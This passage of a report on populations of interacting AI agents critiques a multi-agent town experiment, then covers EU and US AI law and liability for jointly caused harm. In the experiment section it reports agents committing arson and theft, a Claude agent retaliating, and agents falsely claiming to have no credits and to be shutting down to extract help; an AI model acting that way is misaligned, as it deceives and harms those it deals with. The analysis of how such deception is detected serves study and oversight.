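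Grok's violations fell sharply in the mixed town, but the agents' roles changed as well as their neighbours. Grok agents filled all ten roles in the all-Grok town but only three in the mixed town (scientist, capability architect and intelligence specialist). A fairer comparison would use the same three roles in both towns. The all-Grok town also lasted only a few days, and much of its violence was retaliation, so the Grok agents in the mixed town may have met less provocation. That would still be an effect of their neighbours, but a different one from learning their norms. Akkil and colleagues credit a "low-violation majority" for the improvement, yet elsewhere they describe the Claude agents in the same town as living among a "high-violation majority". Their figures fit the first description better, because two Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 violations.

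The evidence that Claude got worse is very weak. It consists of three violations in 8,168 actions, all by one agent, Kade, in a single quarrel on the tenth day. A Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the town library twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole credits from it twice. The threat does not fit the study's definition of a crime.

Kade took 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town without a violation. In the mixed town, it committed three violations in 4,122 actions. At that rate, one would expect 1.3 violations in 1,826 actions, and none about a quarter of the time. The other nine agents in the all-Claude town committed no crimes either, so the difference may be real. Even so, the difference is better evidence that an agent may retaliate when another keeps burning down its home than that exposure to badly behaved agents gradually corrupts it.

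The experiment also included no town with only one agent. It compared populations with each other, and even the all-Claude town had ten agents. The results therefore support the claim that it matters which other agents an agent is placed with, but they cannot show how misleading a test of one agent alone would have been. The comparison by Shen and colleagues is better evidence on that question.

Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and found the same general pattern, but they published figures for only one representative run of each and do not claim to rank the models. To save money, they used each company's cheaper models, which may behave differently from its best ones. Ten agents is also a small population. Emergence AI has a commercial interest in how people test and control agents.

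Some agents may also have been playing the characters their instructions gave them. The instructions described punching others as a way to assert "social dominance", in the same passage that called violence criminal. The arson tool's description reserved it for characters driven to "destruction, revenge, or chaos", and the conflict mediator's role was to create conflict, including through physical confrontation. The differences between models are still informative because every model received the same instructions. But the crime rates do not carry over to ordinary business use, where a customer-service agent, for example, has no tool for arson.

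### How the deception count shrank

A lie doesn't show up in the logs as the use of a forbidden tool, so Akkil and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify all 70,489 logged actions. They checked every action it flagged as deception against the town's records of credits, votes and events, and confirmed 12 of 28 flags in the mixed town and 5 of 16 in the Gemini town.

Some flags were clearly wrong. One Gemini agent complained that another had stolen five credits and committed arson, and the detector marked the complaint as a fabrication although the records confirmed it. Sixteen of the 28 flags in the mixed town were discarded. Seven of these were false alarms like this one or mislabelled offers to buy votes, and nine concerned claims that no record could settle. The detector was therefore right in between 12 and 21 of the 28 cases, or 43% to 75%. In the Gemini town the range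 is 31% to 81%.

The detector can also miss lies. Technical failures left a few hundred actions unclassified, and the model received only the first 300 characters of each action's details. It may also have been less likely to flag deception in the Gemini town, whose agents ran on a model from the same family. The audit corrected false alarms but did not search for deception the detector had missed.

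The town with no crimes had the most confirmed deception, which the crime figures did not capture. Claude agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down, though records showed they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such cases. They excluded 11 other flags because the agents had spread the false claims as part of declared experiments on how the town would respond. The 29 flags come from about six episodes, because a false plea sent to five agents counts as five flags.

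### Whether problems take days to appear

Akkil and colleagues report that, within the first week, the towns' crime curves had separated and the label they later gave each town, such as "collapse" or "stable deliberative governance", was essentially settled. If this holds generally, a week of observation could replace months of testing, and a regulator could use early measurements as a warning.

The claim is weaker than it sounds because all the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents were dead by the end of the week, so two of the five towns had already reached their outcome. Akkil and colleagues also looked back at runs whose endings they knew, and they chose the labels themselves. A proper test would predict the endings of new runs from their first week and count how many predictions were correct.

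The automated detector's daily counts show what a one-week test would have missed. They overstate crimes because they include attempts and descriptions of crimes, but they cover the whole period. By the seventh day, the Gemini town had reached about a quarter of its eventual total and the mixed town about a fifth. The Claude town's 29 flags all came after the ninth day. A tester who stopped after a week would have correctly judged the Gemini town violent and the Claude town orderly, but would have missed the false pleas for credits and Kade's thefts in the mixed town on the tenth day.

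This is the experiment's best evidence that some problems appear only over time, but it does not show that interaction caused the delay. The false pleas needed other agents to receive them, but they may have appeared late because credits became scarcer or because the agents' growing memories changed how they acted. Running one agent for 15 days among scripted neighbours would help separate these explanations.

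*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives much more dramatic figures for how agents' behaviour might gradually depart from its original purpose. In its simulations, task success falls from 87.3% to 50.6%, and drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions. No company's agents ran for the 18 months that the longest simulation represents, and the simulation's own settings determined which answers counted as correct. The figures follow from Rath's assumptions and are not evidence that real agents drift at that rate.

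Rath suggests plausible causes. Old material may crowd an agent's context, or the agent may receive inputs unlike its training data. Its own outputs may also come back to it as inputs, so that one needlessly long answer makes another more likely. None of these causes requires a second agent, so a long test of one agent could reveal them. Even if Rath's figures came from real agents, they would therefore mainly support longer tests, rather than show that testing an agent in isolation fails.

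There is good evidence that agents behave differently around other agents, most of it from experiments lasting hours. The evidence that being around other agents causes new problems after days or weeks comes mainly from two towns, each run once.

### What a test of one agent still shows

Approving an agent in isolation may not prove that a population is safe, but it can still be useful. In Emergence World, Gemini agents had the highest rate of violations and Claude agents the lowest, both when grouped with agents of the same model and in the mixed town. Only Grok's rate changed much, from nearly Gemini's level in the single-model setting to about GPT-5-mini's in the mixed town. The single-model results would therefore have helped someone choose agents for the mixed town. The results from Opus 4.5 also suggest that improving individual agents sometimes improves the group.

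If an agent's behaviour depends on its neighbours, a test among one set of neighbours may not hold for another, just as a test of the agent alone may not hold for a population. Akkil and colleagues propose testing agents in representative mixtures, but a population of ten agents drawn from four models can have 286 different mixtures, even without counting which model takes which role. In an open environment, the mixture may also change after the test.

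Some safeguards avoid this problem because they do not rely on the agent's choices. Akkil and colleagues recommend software that checks each action before it happens and blocks it unless it meets set conditions. If a payment cannot go through without a person's signed approval, no other agent can persuade the paying agent to make it without that approval. A tester can check such a block on a single agent, and the result will hold when other agents are present, as long as they cannot forge the approval or change the software. The method works for actions that a rule can identify one at a time. It would not have stopped the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied, because they only set prices, which any seller must be able to do.

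## What current AI law says about interacting agents

The EU AI Act does not mention AI agents, but several clauses refer to interaction between AI systems. The most specific of these apply only to high-risk systems and make each provider responsible only for its own product. Other duties apply to the companies that make the most powerful models. American AI safety laws also focus on those companies. Singapore has a framework specifically for agents, but it is voluntary.

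### How the AI Act covers agents

Article 3 of the EU AI Act counts a machine-based system as AI if its designers gave it some autonomy and it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as decisions or recommendations. An agent that orders stock for a shop meets this definition. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission concludes that the Act's rules on AI systems and general-purpose models apply to agents.

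A population of agents fits the definition less well. If agents affect one another only because they buy from the same wholesaler, nobody designed them as a system. The Act also places its main duties on providers, and a population of agents from hundreds of firms has no single provider.

The Commission treats some groups of agents as one system in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft combines several AI systems into one if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. This includes agents that coordinate their actions for a high-risk purpose. A bank therefore could not avoid the rules by dividing a credit decision among four agents, none of which decides alone.

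Nugteren, a policy fellow at the Canadian AI institute Mila who also works on responsible AI at Microsoft, points out in *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems* that this leaves out agents under separate control that serve no common high-risk purpose. In the earlier example of the overcrowded universities, the universities' and applicants' agents had different owners and aims, so the guidelines would not combine them.

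These interpretations are not final. The Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary at this stage", and the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026. Even those will not be binding. The Commission acknowledges in the draft that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act leaves agents in regulatory limbo*, in the trade publication WatersTechnology, reports that the official request for technical standards under the Act does not mention agents. The omission does not exempt agents, but it leaves standards writers without an explicit instruction to address them.

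A few duties apply to all agents. The Act bans harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people. Since August 2026, providers have also had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Nugteren reports that the Commission's draft guidance on this rule counts exchanges of actions as interaction, so an agent must disclose that it is artificial wherever it is likely to deal with a person. But the person does not have to be told that several agents jointly produced the result.

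Most other duties depend on whether a system is high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU product laws, or if its intended purpose is on the list in the Act's Annex III, which includes decisions about access to education. The provider states the intended purpose, for example in the instructions or sales material. The Commission says high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), by the consultancy Management Solutions, matches the earlier date to the Annex III list and the later one to products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the start dates, and in it the European Parliament and Council attribute this to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

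### Interaction between high-risk systems

The universities' admissions agents would be high-risk, so the strictest part of the Act would apply to them. Article 9 requires providers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. The requirement does not exclude risks that come from other systems, and the Act's explanatory recital on risk management refers to interaction between a system and its environment. A provider can foresee that applicants will use agents too, so it should consider what happens if the number of applications suddenly doubles.

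The provider must also evaluate risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3 defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from human behaviour or "interaction with other systems, including other AI systems". Nugteren cites an illustrative experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, in which Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together produced vulnerable software in 43% of cases, compared with under 3% when they worked separately. That experiment was about people who deliberately combine safe models for harmful ends, whereas the universities used their agents as intended. The Act's most direct reference to interaction before release would therefore not apply to them.

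Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or by providing technical information. In the admissions example, the vendor could design its agent to send offers in batches and wait for replies before sending more, and it could warn universities not to rely on last year's acceptance rate. Article 9 also covers only certain kinds of harm. It might cover overcrowded courses, because education is a fundamental right in the EU, but it would not cover a university's unexpected costs.

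Before release, the provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds that suit its intended purpose. A provider cannot test its agent with every agent it might meet. But Nugteren argues that as such encounters become standard, providers will find it harder to claim that the risks were unforeseeable. Nugteren therefore wants guidance under which providers would consider competitive pressure, conflicting instructions and other agents with different objectives.

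Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform after release. "Where relevant", this monitoring "shall include an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems". Recital 155 adds other devices and software, which would include an ordinary pricing program.

The Act does not define "relevant". A provider whose system never exchanges messages with other systems might argue that interaction is not relevant, but the pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied affected each other through prices alone. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin. The Commission could settle much of this uncertainty by asking providers to list the markets, files and other shared resources through which their systems affect others.

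Article 9 also requires providers to evaluate risks revealed by monitoring data as part of risk management. Suppose one vendor supplies six of the twenty universities. Its data would show acceptance rates falling from a half to a quarter at all six in the same year, and it would have to consider whether its agents should respond by doubling their offers. That review could prevent the overcrowding at those six.

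The vendor would still not see the other fourteen universities or the applicants' agents. Article 72 lets it use data from deployers and other sources but gives it no right to demand data from competitors. Nugteren calls this "fragmented visibility", because each provider analyses only what its own system encounters and has no mechanism for sharing the findings.

As deployers, the universities must follow the vendor's instructions and monitor for risks. But Nugteren notes that the Act gives them no standard way to specify, before buying an agent, how it should behave around other systems, or to check that it does so once it is in use.

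### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risk, even when nobody uses their models for a high-risk purpose. Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines this risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the companies that build on the model.

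The word "specific" excludes many population-level risks. If agents running on a much weaker model could cause the same harm, the risk is hardly specific to advanced capabilities. However, *Recital 110* lists disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health among systemic risks, and lists autonomy and access to tools as factors that influence them. The definition therefore fits better when the harm arises only because highly capable agents can plan and act for days without supervision.

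The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) details how providers can meet these duties. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission describes it as a voluntary but adequate way to show compliance. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta is not listed as a signatory. Companies that do not sign must still meet the Act's duties. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*, on an independent website about the Act, the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, but providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

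The safety chapter refers to interaction in several places. Among the possible sources of systemic risk, it lists:

- a model's tendency to collude with other AI systems
- its tendency to miscoordinate or come into conflict with them
- access to other AI systems as tools
- interactions with other models and systems in general

The chapter also suggests "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as ways to identify models, specialised communication protocols and tools for monitoring incidents.

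Under the Code, signatories take collusion and miscoordination into account as potential sources of risk when they identify risks, and safe ecosystems of agents are one of eight examples of safeguards. Nugteren interprets the Code as requiring providers to evaluate models for both tendencies and to adopt safeguards for groups of agents, but the wording is weaker than that. A signatory could consider collusion, decide that it creates no systemic risk, and run no tests for it.

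Every signatory's list includes four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Interaction between agents could contribute to any of them, for instance if agents helped one another avoid shutdown. For other risks, including those to public health, the signatory first decides whether the risk is systemic. If it is, the signatory must develop scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and continue monitoring after release.

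These tests must at least match how customers are likely to use the model, including similar scaffolds and tools. This may be the Code's most useful requirement for populations of agents, because if customers will run a model in teams, the provider has good reason to test it in teams. The Commission cites this passage, along with those on interaction and safe ecosystems, to show that the model rules already address agents.

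### The United States and Singapore

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, regulates companies that develop frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident involving certain conduct by the model could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That conduct includes helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, closely follows the Californian law. Neither law treats interaction among agents as a separate danger.

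The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, is not yet law. It uses the same computing threshold and would impose more duties on larger developers. All frontier developers would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Large ones would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit, and the largest, about five companies, would have to pay an outside organisation for continuing assessment.

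The bill would override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including parts of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. States could still regulate companies that use AI, which matters for populations of agents because many links between agents form only when companies put the agents to use.

The bill would also allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order could last 45 days and a final one 90. The power is unusual among these texts because it could affect all the agents running on a model at once, whoever owns them. But it would also stop or limit uses of the model unrelated to the danger.

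Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority addresses interaction more directly in its 2026 Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. Nugteren reports that the framework warns that system-level risks can arise when agents interact, and that one agent's mistakes can quickly spread to others. Companies are not legally required to follow the framework.

### Five hundred agents and one medicine

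Suppose wholesalers hold 40,000 packs of a medicine. Five hundred pharmacies and clinics buy it through AI purchasing agents, which come from several vendors but all run on one of two models. Each agent can see how much stock remains. It normally orders 20 packs a week, but orders four weeks' supply when the stock falls quickly. One evening, a few agents place ordinary bulk orders. Other agents respond to the falling stock, which makes it fall faster. By morning all 500 have ordered 80 packs each, leaving none for hospitals that order by phone.

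No agent malfunctioned, and none is high-risk. Buying supplies is not on the Annex III list. In the July 2026 amendments, the European Parliament and Council explain that a safety component must be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. Systems that only automate a task or make a service more efficient do not count, so the AI Act classifies an agent that buys medicine the same way as one that buys printer paper.

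The table shows which duties arise under each text.

| Text | Does a duty arise? | For whom? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 4: AI literacy | Yes, but it would not prevent the shortage | Vendors and the 500 firms, which must support their staff's understanding of AI |
| AI Act, Article 5: banned practices | The bans apply, but nobody has broken them | Vendors and firms |
| AI Act, Article 9: risk management | No, because the agents are not high-risk | Nobody |
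| AI Act, Article 50: transparency | Only if an agent is likely to deal with a person | Vendors |
| AI Act, Article 72: monitoring interaction | No, because the agents are not high-risk | Nobody |
| AI Act, Article 79: investigating a risk | Possibly | A national authority, with which vendors and firms must cooperate |
| AI Act, Article 82: systems that comply but are still dangerous | No, because the agents are not high-risk | Nobody |
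| AI Act, Article 55, and the Code: systemic risk | General duties if the models are powerful enough, but probably none that covers this shortage | The two model providers |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | General duties for frontier models, but none specific to the shortage | The two model developers |
| FRONTIER Act, if it passes | General duties for frontier models, and possibly an emergency order | The two model developers |

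Under Article 79, a national authority that has sufficient reason to suspect that an AI system endangers health must evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. The purchasing agents comply because hardly any requirements apply to them. Article 82 also lets an authority act against a system that complies but remains dangerous, though only if the system is high-risk.

Even if Article 82 covered every AI system, an authority would struggle to identify a dangerous one. Each agent bought 0.2% of the stock, so stopping any one of them would have saved at most 80 packs if the rest had still placed their orders. The authority would have to act against many products at once.

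The two model providers may be able to see more than anyone else, if the agents' requests pass through their servers. If their models are powerful enough, they must also assess systemic risks, which can include serious consequences for public health. But they could reasonably argue that a simple reordering program would have emptied the warehouses too, so this risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities. That argument would be weaker if nobody had told the agents to build reserves and the agents had worked out for themselves that they should buy before others did.

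American law would add little. SB 53 would not cover the shortage, even if more than 50 patients came to serious harm, because lawful purchases of medicine are not among the kinds of conduct it lists. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce might be able to suspend both models if the shortage threatened enough lives, but an order the next morning could not restore stock that had disappeared overnight.

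Other laws may apply. The law firm Steptoe notes that, depending on what they do, agents are subject to EU rules on data protection, cybersecurity and product liability. Nugteren argues that competition law or rules for particular sectors, such as healthcare, may be better suited to some multi-agent risks.

### Guidance or new law

Nugteren and The Future Society, a non-profit organisation, think the existing EU AI Act can provide much of the regulation needed. The Act covers an agent's underlying model and the finished system separately, so it can place duties on the model provider, the system provider and the deployer. In The Future Society's analysis, *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, Staes-Polet (2025) argues that model providers have a particular responsibility because of their expertise and resources, but calls it an open question whether agents qualify as high-risk.

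Nugteren argues that guidance and standards would have to call on providers of high-risk systems and general-purpose models to test foreseeable interactions, document how their products behave under competition, and disclose when they have not tested them with other agents. System providers and deployers should do most of the testing in their own settings, because they know where the agents will work. The Commission and standards bodies could introduce much of this without new legislation, and the delay to the high-risk rules gives them time.

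The opposing position is that a law built on intended purpose cannot cover outcomes that nobody intended. Paz takes a similar view, arguing that risk-based regulation fails because of the nature of complex systems. A provider's stated purpose determines whether strict duties apply and what the provider tests. No vendor intended its agents to empty the warehouses, so nobody assessed that possibility.

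This argument is overstated if it means that the Act ignores unintended harm, because Article 9 covers foreseeable risks whether or not anyone intended them. The admissions vendors, for example, would have had to consider the applicants' agents. The argument is stronger as a point about which systems the strict duties cover. The purchasing agents' purpose looked harmless, so those duties did not apply, and their vendors never had to look for unintended effects.

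Commission guidance cannot make Article 72 bind a vendor whose agents are not high-risk, however broadly it interprets "where relevant". Nugteren accepts that such agents may together create risks that no provider has to assess. Nugteren therefore suggests that the Commission consider using its existing power to add categories to Annex III, and cites The Future Society's argument that agents may warrant such an update.

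Yousefi, Billi and Rotolo would classify any system with a high degree of autonomy as high-risk, whatever its use. Nugteren would also consider whether an agent can start actions without a prompt and which tools it can use. An agent that only queries a search engine would face lighter rules than one with access to financial systems. Nugteren's test seems better, although the purchasing agents show that even routine tools can cause harm when enough agents use them at once.

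If the Commission classified purchasing agents as high-risk, each vendor would have to consider the danger of a run on stock. A vendor with 100 customers might limit each of them to the usual 20 packs. The other 400 agents could still take 32,000 packs, and the vendor's own customers would have smaller reserves than their competitors. A vendor acting alone has little reason to choose a strict limit, even though every buyer might be better off if all vendors chose one.

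A common technical standard could help the vendors act together, and Nugteren wants standards to include tests of interaction. But the people who write the standard would have to anticipate this kind of run, and a fixed limit could be too low for a clinic during an outbreak. Someone would also have to know that 500 agents from different vendors were buying from the same stock, and the Act does not require anyone to find out.

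## Who is responsible for an outcome no single agent caused

The hospitals that found the medicine warehouses empty would have nobody obvious to sue. If a kettle catches fire, its owner knows which product did the damage and can claim compensation from the maker. But when many agents produce a harm together, a court has to determine separately which agents contributed, which person or company is behind each one, and who should pay or put things right.

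Suppose a farmer asks an agent from Company X to water a field that needs 100,000 litres. X's agent passes the job to an irrigation planner from Company Y. Y's planner then calls an agent from Company Z to run the pumps. The farmer chose only X's agent. Each agent adds 30% in case the week is dry, without knowing that the others do the same, so the pumps deliver about 220,000 litres. The soil can absorb 180,000. The rest runs into a neighbour's barn and ruins seed worth $90,000. If any one agent had not added its 30%, the field would have received 169,000 litres and the barn would have stayed dry.

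### Four doctrines and three companies

In a June 2026 post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Anita Srinivasan examines chains like this one, in which one company's agent picks another company's agent during the task. Srinivasan argues that AI liability rules assume that a person authorised a specific system and that a victim can identify its developer.

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. In American law, the maker of a component is generally liable if the component itself is defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in building it into a product that proved defective. Srinivasan points out that this assumes somebody chose fixed components in advance. A court would have to decide whether X "assembled" an irrigation product, even though X never specified Y's or Z's agent. The neighbour would also struggle to show a defect, since a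 30% margin is sensible by itself. The claim could still succeed with records of how X's agent finds partners. If X allowed only partners from a list it had tested, it resembles a manufacturer that buys parts. If X let its agent hire any agent on the internet, the neighbour could argue that this freedom was the defect.

An employer is usually liable for harm that employees cause in the course of their work. Srinivasan argues that this rule needs a principal, someone on whose behalf the agent acts and who authorised what the agent did. That chain of authority breaks when AI agents pass work between companies on their own. A more basic obstacle is that American agency law recognises only people and organisations with legal capacity as agents, as Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2026). Kolt therefore treats that law as a source of principles and does not apply it directly to software.

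Under one of those principles, an agent may normally appoint a subagent only if the principal has indicated consent, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. The farmer's settings and X's terms of service could show whether X's agent had that consent. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that courts use the log of an agent's interactions to find where it departed from its authorised task. That helps when an agent strays, but all three irrigation agents stuck to their tasks.

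Kolt also warns against copying agency law too closely. Because a principal's liability depends on control, a company could escape liability by controlling its agents less. Kolt suggests adapting a related rule that makes principals liable for their own carelessness in selecting or supervising an agent. This rule covers only foreseeable harm, so X could reply that it knew nothing of the other companies' margins. That reply would fail if X's engineers had seen margins pile up in tests.

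Courts can also hold several wrongdoers "jointly and severally" liable for one loss. The neighbour could then collect the whole $90,000 from any of them, and whoever pays could claim shares from the rest. Srinivasan objects that most systems do not record what agents pass to one another, so a victim can hardly prove which agent caused the harm and a court has no basis for dividing fault. A log showing 130,000, then 169,000, then 219,700 litres would establish how the flood happened but not that anyone was careless, because each company could defend its own margin. The neighbour also needs to prove less than Srinivasan suggests. Joint and several liability requires proof that a company contributed, but not how much, so the exact shares matter mainly when the companies sue each other.

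California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, has applied since January 2026. It bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which that defence had succeeded. It gives the example of Air Canada, which argued unsuccessfully that its chatbot was a separate legal entity after the chatbot misinformed a passenger about a discount. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars.

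Srinivasan complains that AB 316 does not specify which of three companies loses the defence that the AI acted autonomously. On its wording, all three lose it, and so does the farmer. The weakness is that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence of anyone else's fault. X can therefore blame Y and Z without mentioning autonomy, and the neighbour still has to prove every element of the claim.

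To fill these gaps, Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff between agents and a verifiable identity for each agent. Legislators would then set a rule for dividing liability, such as presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. This fits Kolt's suggestion that liability should depend on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it. X's agent had information on what the field needed and could have sent a maximum with the job.

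But many populations have no coordinating agent. The pricing agents that Fish and colleagues studied never handed each other anything, so a log of handoffs would be empty and the presumption would apply to nobody. Their customers would instead need records of what each agent observed and how it responded.

### What an agent ID records

A lawsuit needs a defendant with a name and an address. Companies have to register partly for this reason. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that autonomous agents should have to register too. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check that its registration was valid. Revoking the registration would work as an off-switch, because the agent could no longer find customers or suppliers.

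An agent ID links a running agent to the person or organisation behind it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for each instance, which is roughly a single chat session. The ID would contain a unique identifier and information such as safety documentation, past incidents, and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or were created by it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that OAuth tokens, an existing credential that lets software use an account without its password, cannot connect an agent's dealings with different parties or link subagents to their creator.

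Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from a workshop held in August. The agent's owner registers it with a third party and receives an identifier. Like a car's number plate, the identifier means little to a passer-by, but the registry can trace it. A separate profile lists the agent's models, test results and provider, the person or company it acts for, what it may do and who gave permission. A shop could ignore this information for a small sale, while a bank could demand proof of authority before a large transfer.

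Copies and short-lived agents make it harder to establish who is responsible for an action. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a home assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve a slow internet connection and brings in other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI asks why the house has been using a defence contractor's network, and some of the agents no longer exist. They propose requiring the managing agent to issue each copy a signed token with narrow powers, such as permission to spend up to $100. Every action carries a signature, so an investigator can trace it to the owner after the copy has gone, without having to decide whether the seventeen copies are one agent or seventeen.

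This works only if the links are genuine. Chan and colleagues point out that a user can break the link between an agent and its successor by pasting the old inputs into a new session. An attacker can attach someone else's valid ID to a different agent, and people who run agents on their own computers have no provider to issue IDs. Chan and colleagues therefore conclude that an ID should not be the only evidence in an investigation.

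Researchers disagree somewhat about whether registration can be voluntary. Hadfield and colleagues say their design could start with industry standards and no new law. In her own article, Hadfield writes that private registries can manage relations only among their members and the parties to a transaction, so anyone else needs a public registry. The farmer's neighbour, who never dealt with any agent, would therefore need a public one. Arbel and colleagues add that owners who fear liability will prefer agents that are hard to trace, which is a good reason to doubt that the riskiest agents would be registered voluntarily.

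Identifying agents puts users' privacy at risk, because an agent that shops, travels and makes appointments for someone leaves a record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that timestamps and incident details could reveal who the user is, and that hackers or governments could obtain the database linking IDs to accounts. Hadfield and colleagues would have a neutral third party hold the sensitive data and release it only through legal process. They also favour "pairwise" identifiers, which in existing identity systems show each counterparty a different identifier for the same user. This prevents two shops from combining their records, but it also prevents two victims from discovering that the same agent harmed them both unless the registry helps.

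### Why identity does not settle the shares

With a perfect ID system, the neighbour would learn within minutes that the agents belonged to X, Y and Z and were working for the farmer. The IDs would not show how any agent affected the amount of water. A complete log would show that, but it would not determine how much of the $90,000 each company owes.

Computer scientists who study failures in teams of agents have tried to define which agent is responsible. *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction could have reversed the failure. If the margins count as mistakes, the decisive error is X's margin, because without it the total would have been 169,000 litres. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) instead assigns responsibility to the agent that acted at the step where failure became inevitable. The barn could still have stayed dry after Y's step, so the responsible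 agent is Z's. Applied to the same log, the two definitions therefore identify different companies, and neither identifies Y.

These definitions suit engineers, who need one place to make a repair, but they were not meant for dividing damages. A court could charge each company $30,000 because all three margins were necessary, but that would be a judgement about fairness, which cannot be read from a log. Even an agreed definition is laborious to apply. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) found that people often needed considerable effort to identify the agent and step responsible. It also tested language models that read the log all at once, step by step, or by repeatedly halving it. According to *DCFA*, existing methods get worse as logs get longer, which is a serious limitation for agents that interact for weeks.

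Paying the neighbour doesn't fix the system either. The three companies would still have to agree which agent adds a margin, or have each agent report the margin it has already added. Ordering only X to change its agent would prevent this flood from recurring, but not a similar one if Y's agent later works with two other companies that add margins.

### Ways to avoid dividing the blame

Strict liability would make the deployer pay whether or not it was careless. The neighbour could claim from the farmer, who chose to use an agent and is easy to find, and the farmer could try to recover the money from the companies. Hadfield notes that where the deployer is not obvious, such a rule depends on registration. Arbel and colleagues object that liability does not deter people who had no practical way to prevent the harm, and the farmer had no way to see the margins. The farmer could still decide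 whether to use agents at all, so the rule would have some effect on behaviour. A harder problem is that the victim must still prove causation. If hundreds of deployers' agents jointly empty a warehouse, the victim has to connect the loss to particular ones.

A shared fund could pay victims without identifying who caused the harm. The United States taxes each dose of certain vaccines and uses the money to compensate people injured by them. A similar levy of one cent per agent per day would raise $3.65 million a year from a million agents running all year. But a flat levy costs a careful company as much as a reckless one, so it gives nobody a reason to prevent harm. Private insurers could charge more for riskier agents, but they have little data for judging which agents are riskier when the harm depends on the other agents present.

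The case for placing duties on the platform where agents meet is stronger under Kolt's test. A marketplace can see all its sellers' prices, change its rules and suspend accounts, which no single seller can do. It also often has more money than they do. But a platform duty works only where there is a platform, and the irrigation agents found each other through an open protocol with no operator. Strict duties might also push agents from supervised marketplaces to places with no operator to sue.

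The law could instead hold the group itself responsible, as it does a corporation. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), the philosopher Christian List says that a collective counts as an agent if it represents its environment, has goals, and can act on its environment to pursue them. A crowd moving through a square does not qualify, even if it behaves in ways that none of its members intended. List sees corporate liability as a template for harm that nobody can trace to a particular person, because a company can pay when no employee is to blame. He leaves open how a court would punish a group of AI agents, which may have no assets to take.

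Arbel and colleagues propose assigning responsibility to an "A-corp", a company that people own but AI agents run. It would hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits in its own name, so a court could take its money. Argentina's Congress is considering a bill along these lines. Hadfield and colleagues report a similar proposal in Delaware, but warn that owners could use such companies to avoid liability. For example, an owner could put a risky agent into an A-corp that has only $1,000. Under the limited liability that Arbel and colleagues favour, a victim could normally collect no more than that. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already hold a company's owners liable in some cases.

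Even a well-funded A-corp would not solve the neighbour's problem, because X's, Y's and Z's agents might belong to three separate A-corps, and the court would still have to divide $90,000 among three defendants. Treating all the agents as one group fits List's conditions poorly, since they came together for a single job and did not share information about the water. Competing sellers' agents fit even less well, because each pursues its own profit. The groups that fit best are organised teams with a common goal, and most of those already belong to one company that a victim can sue.

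## Monitoring a population of agents

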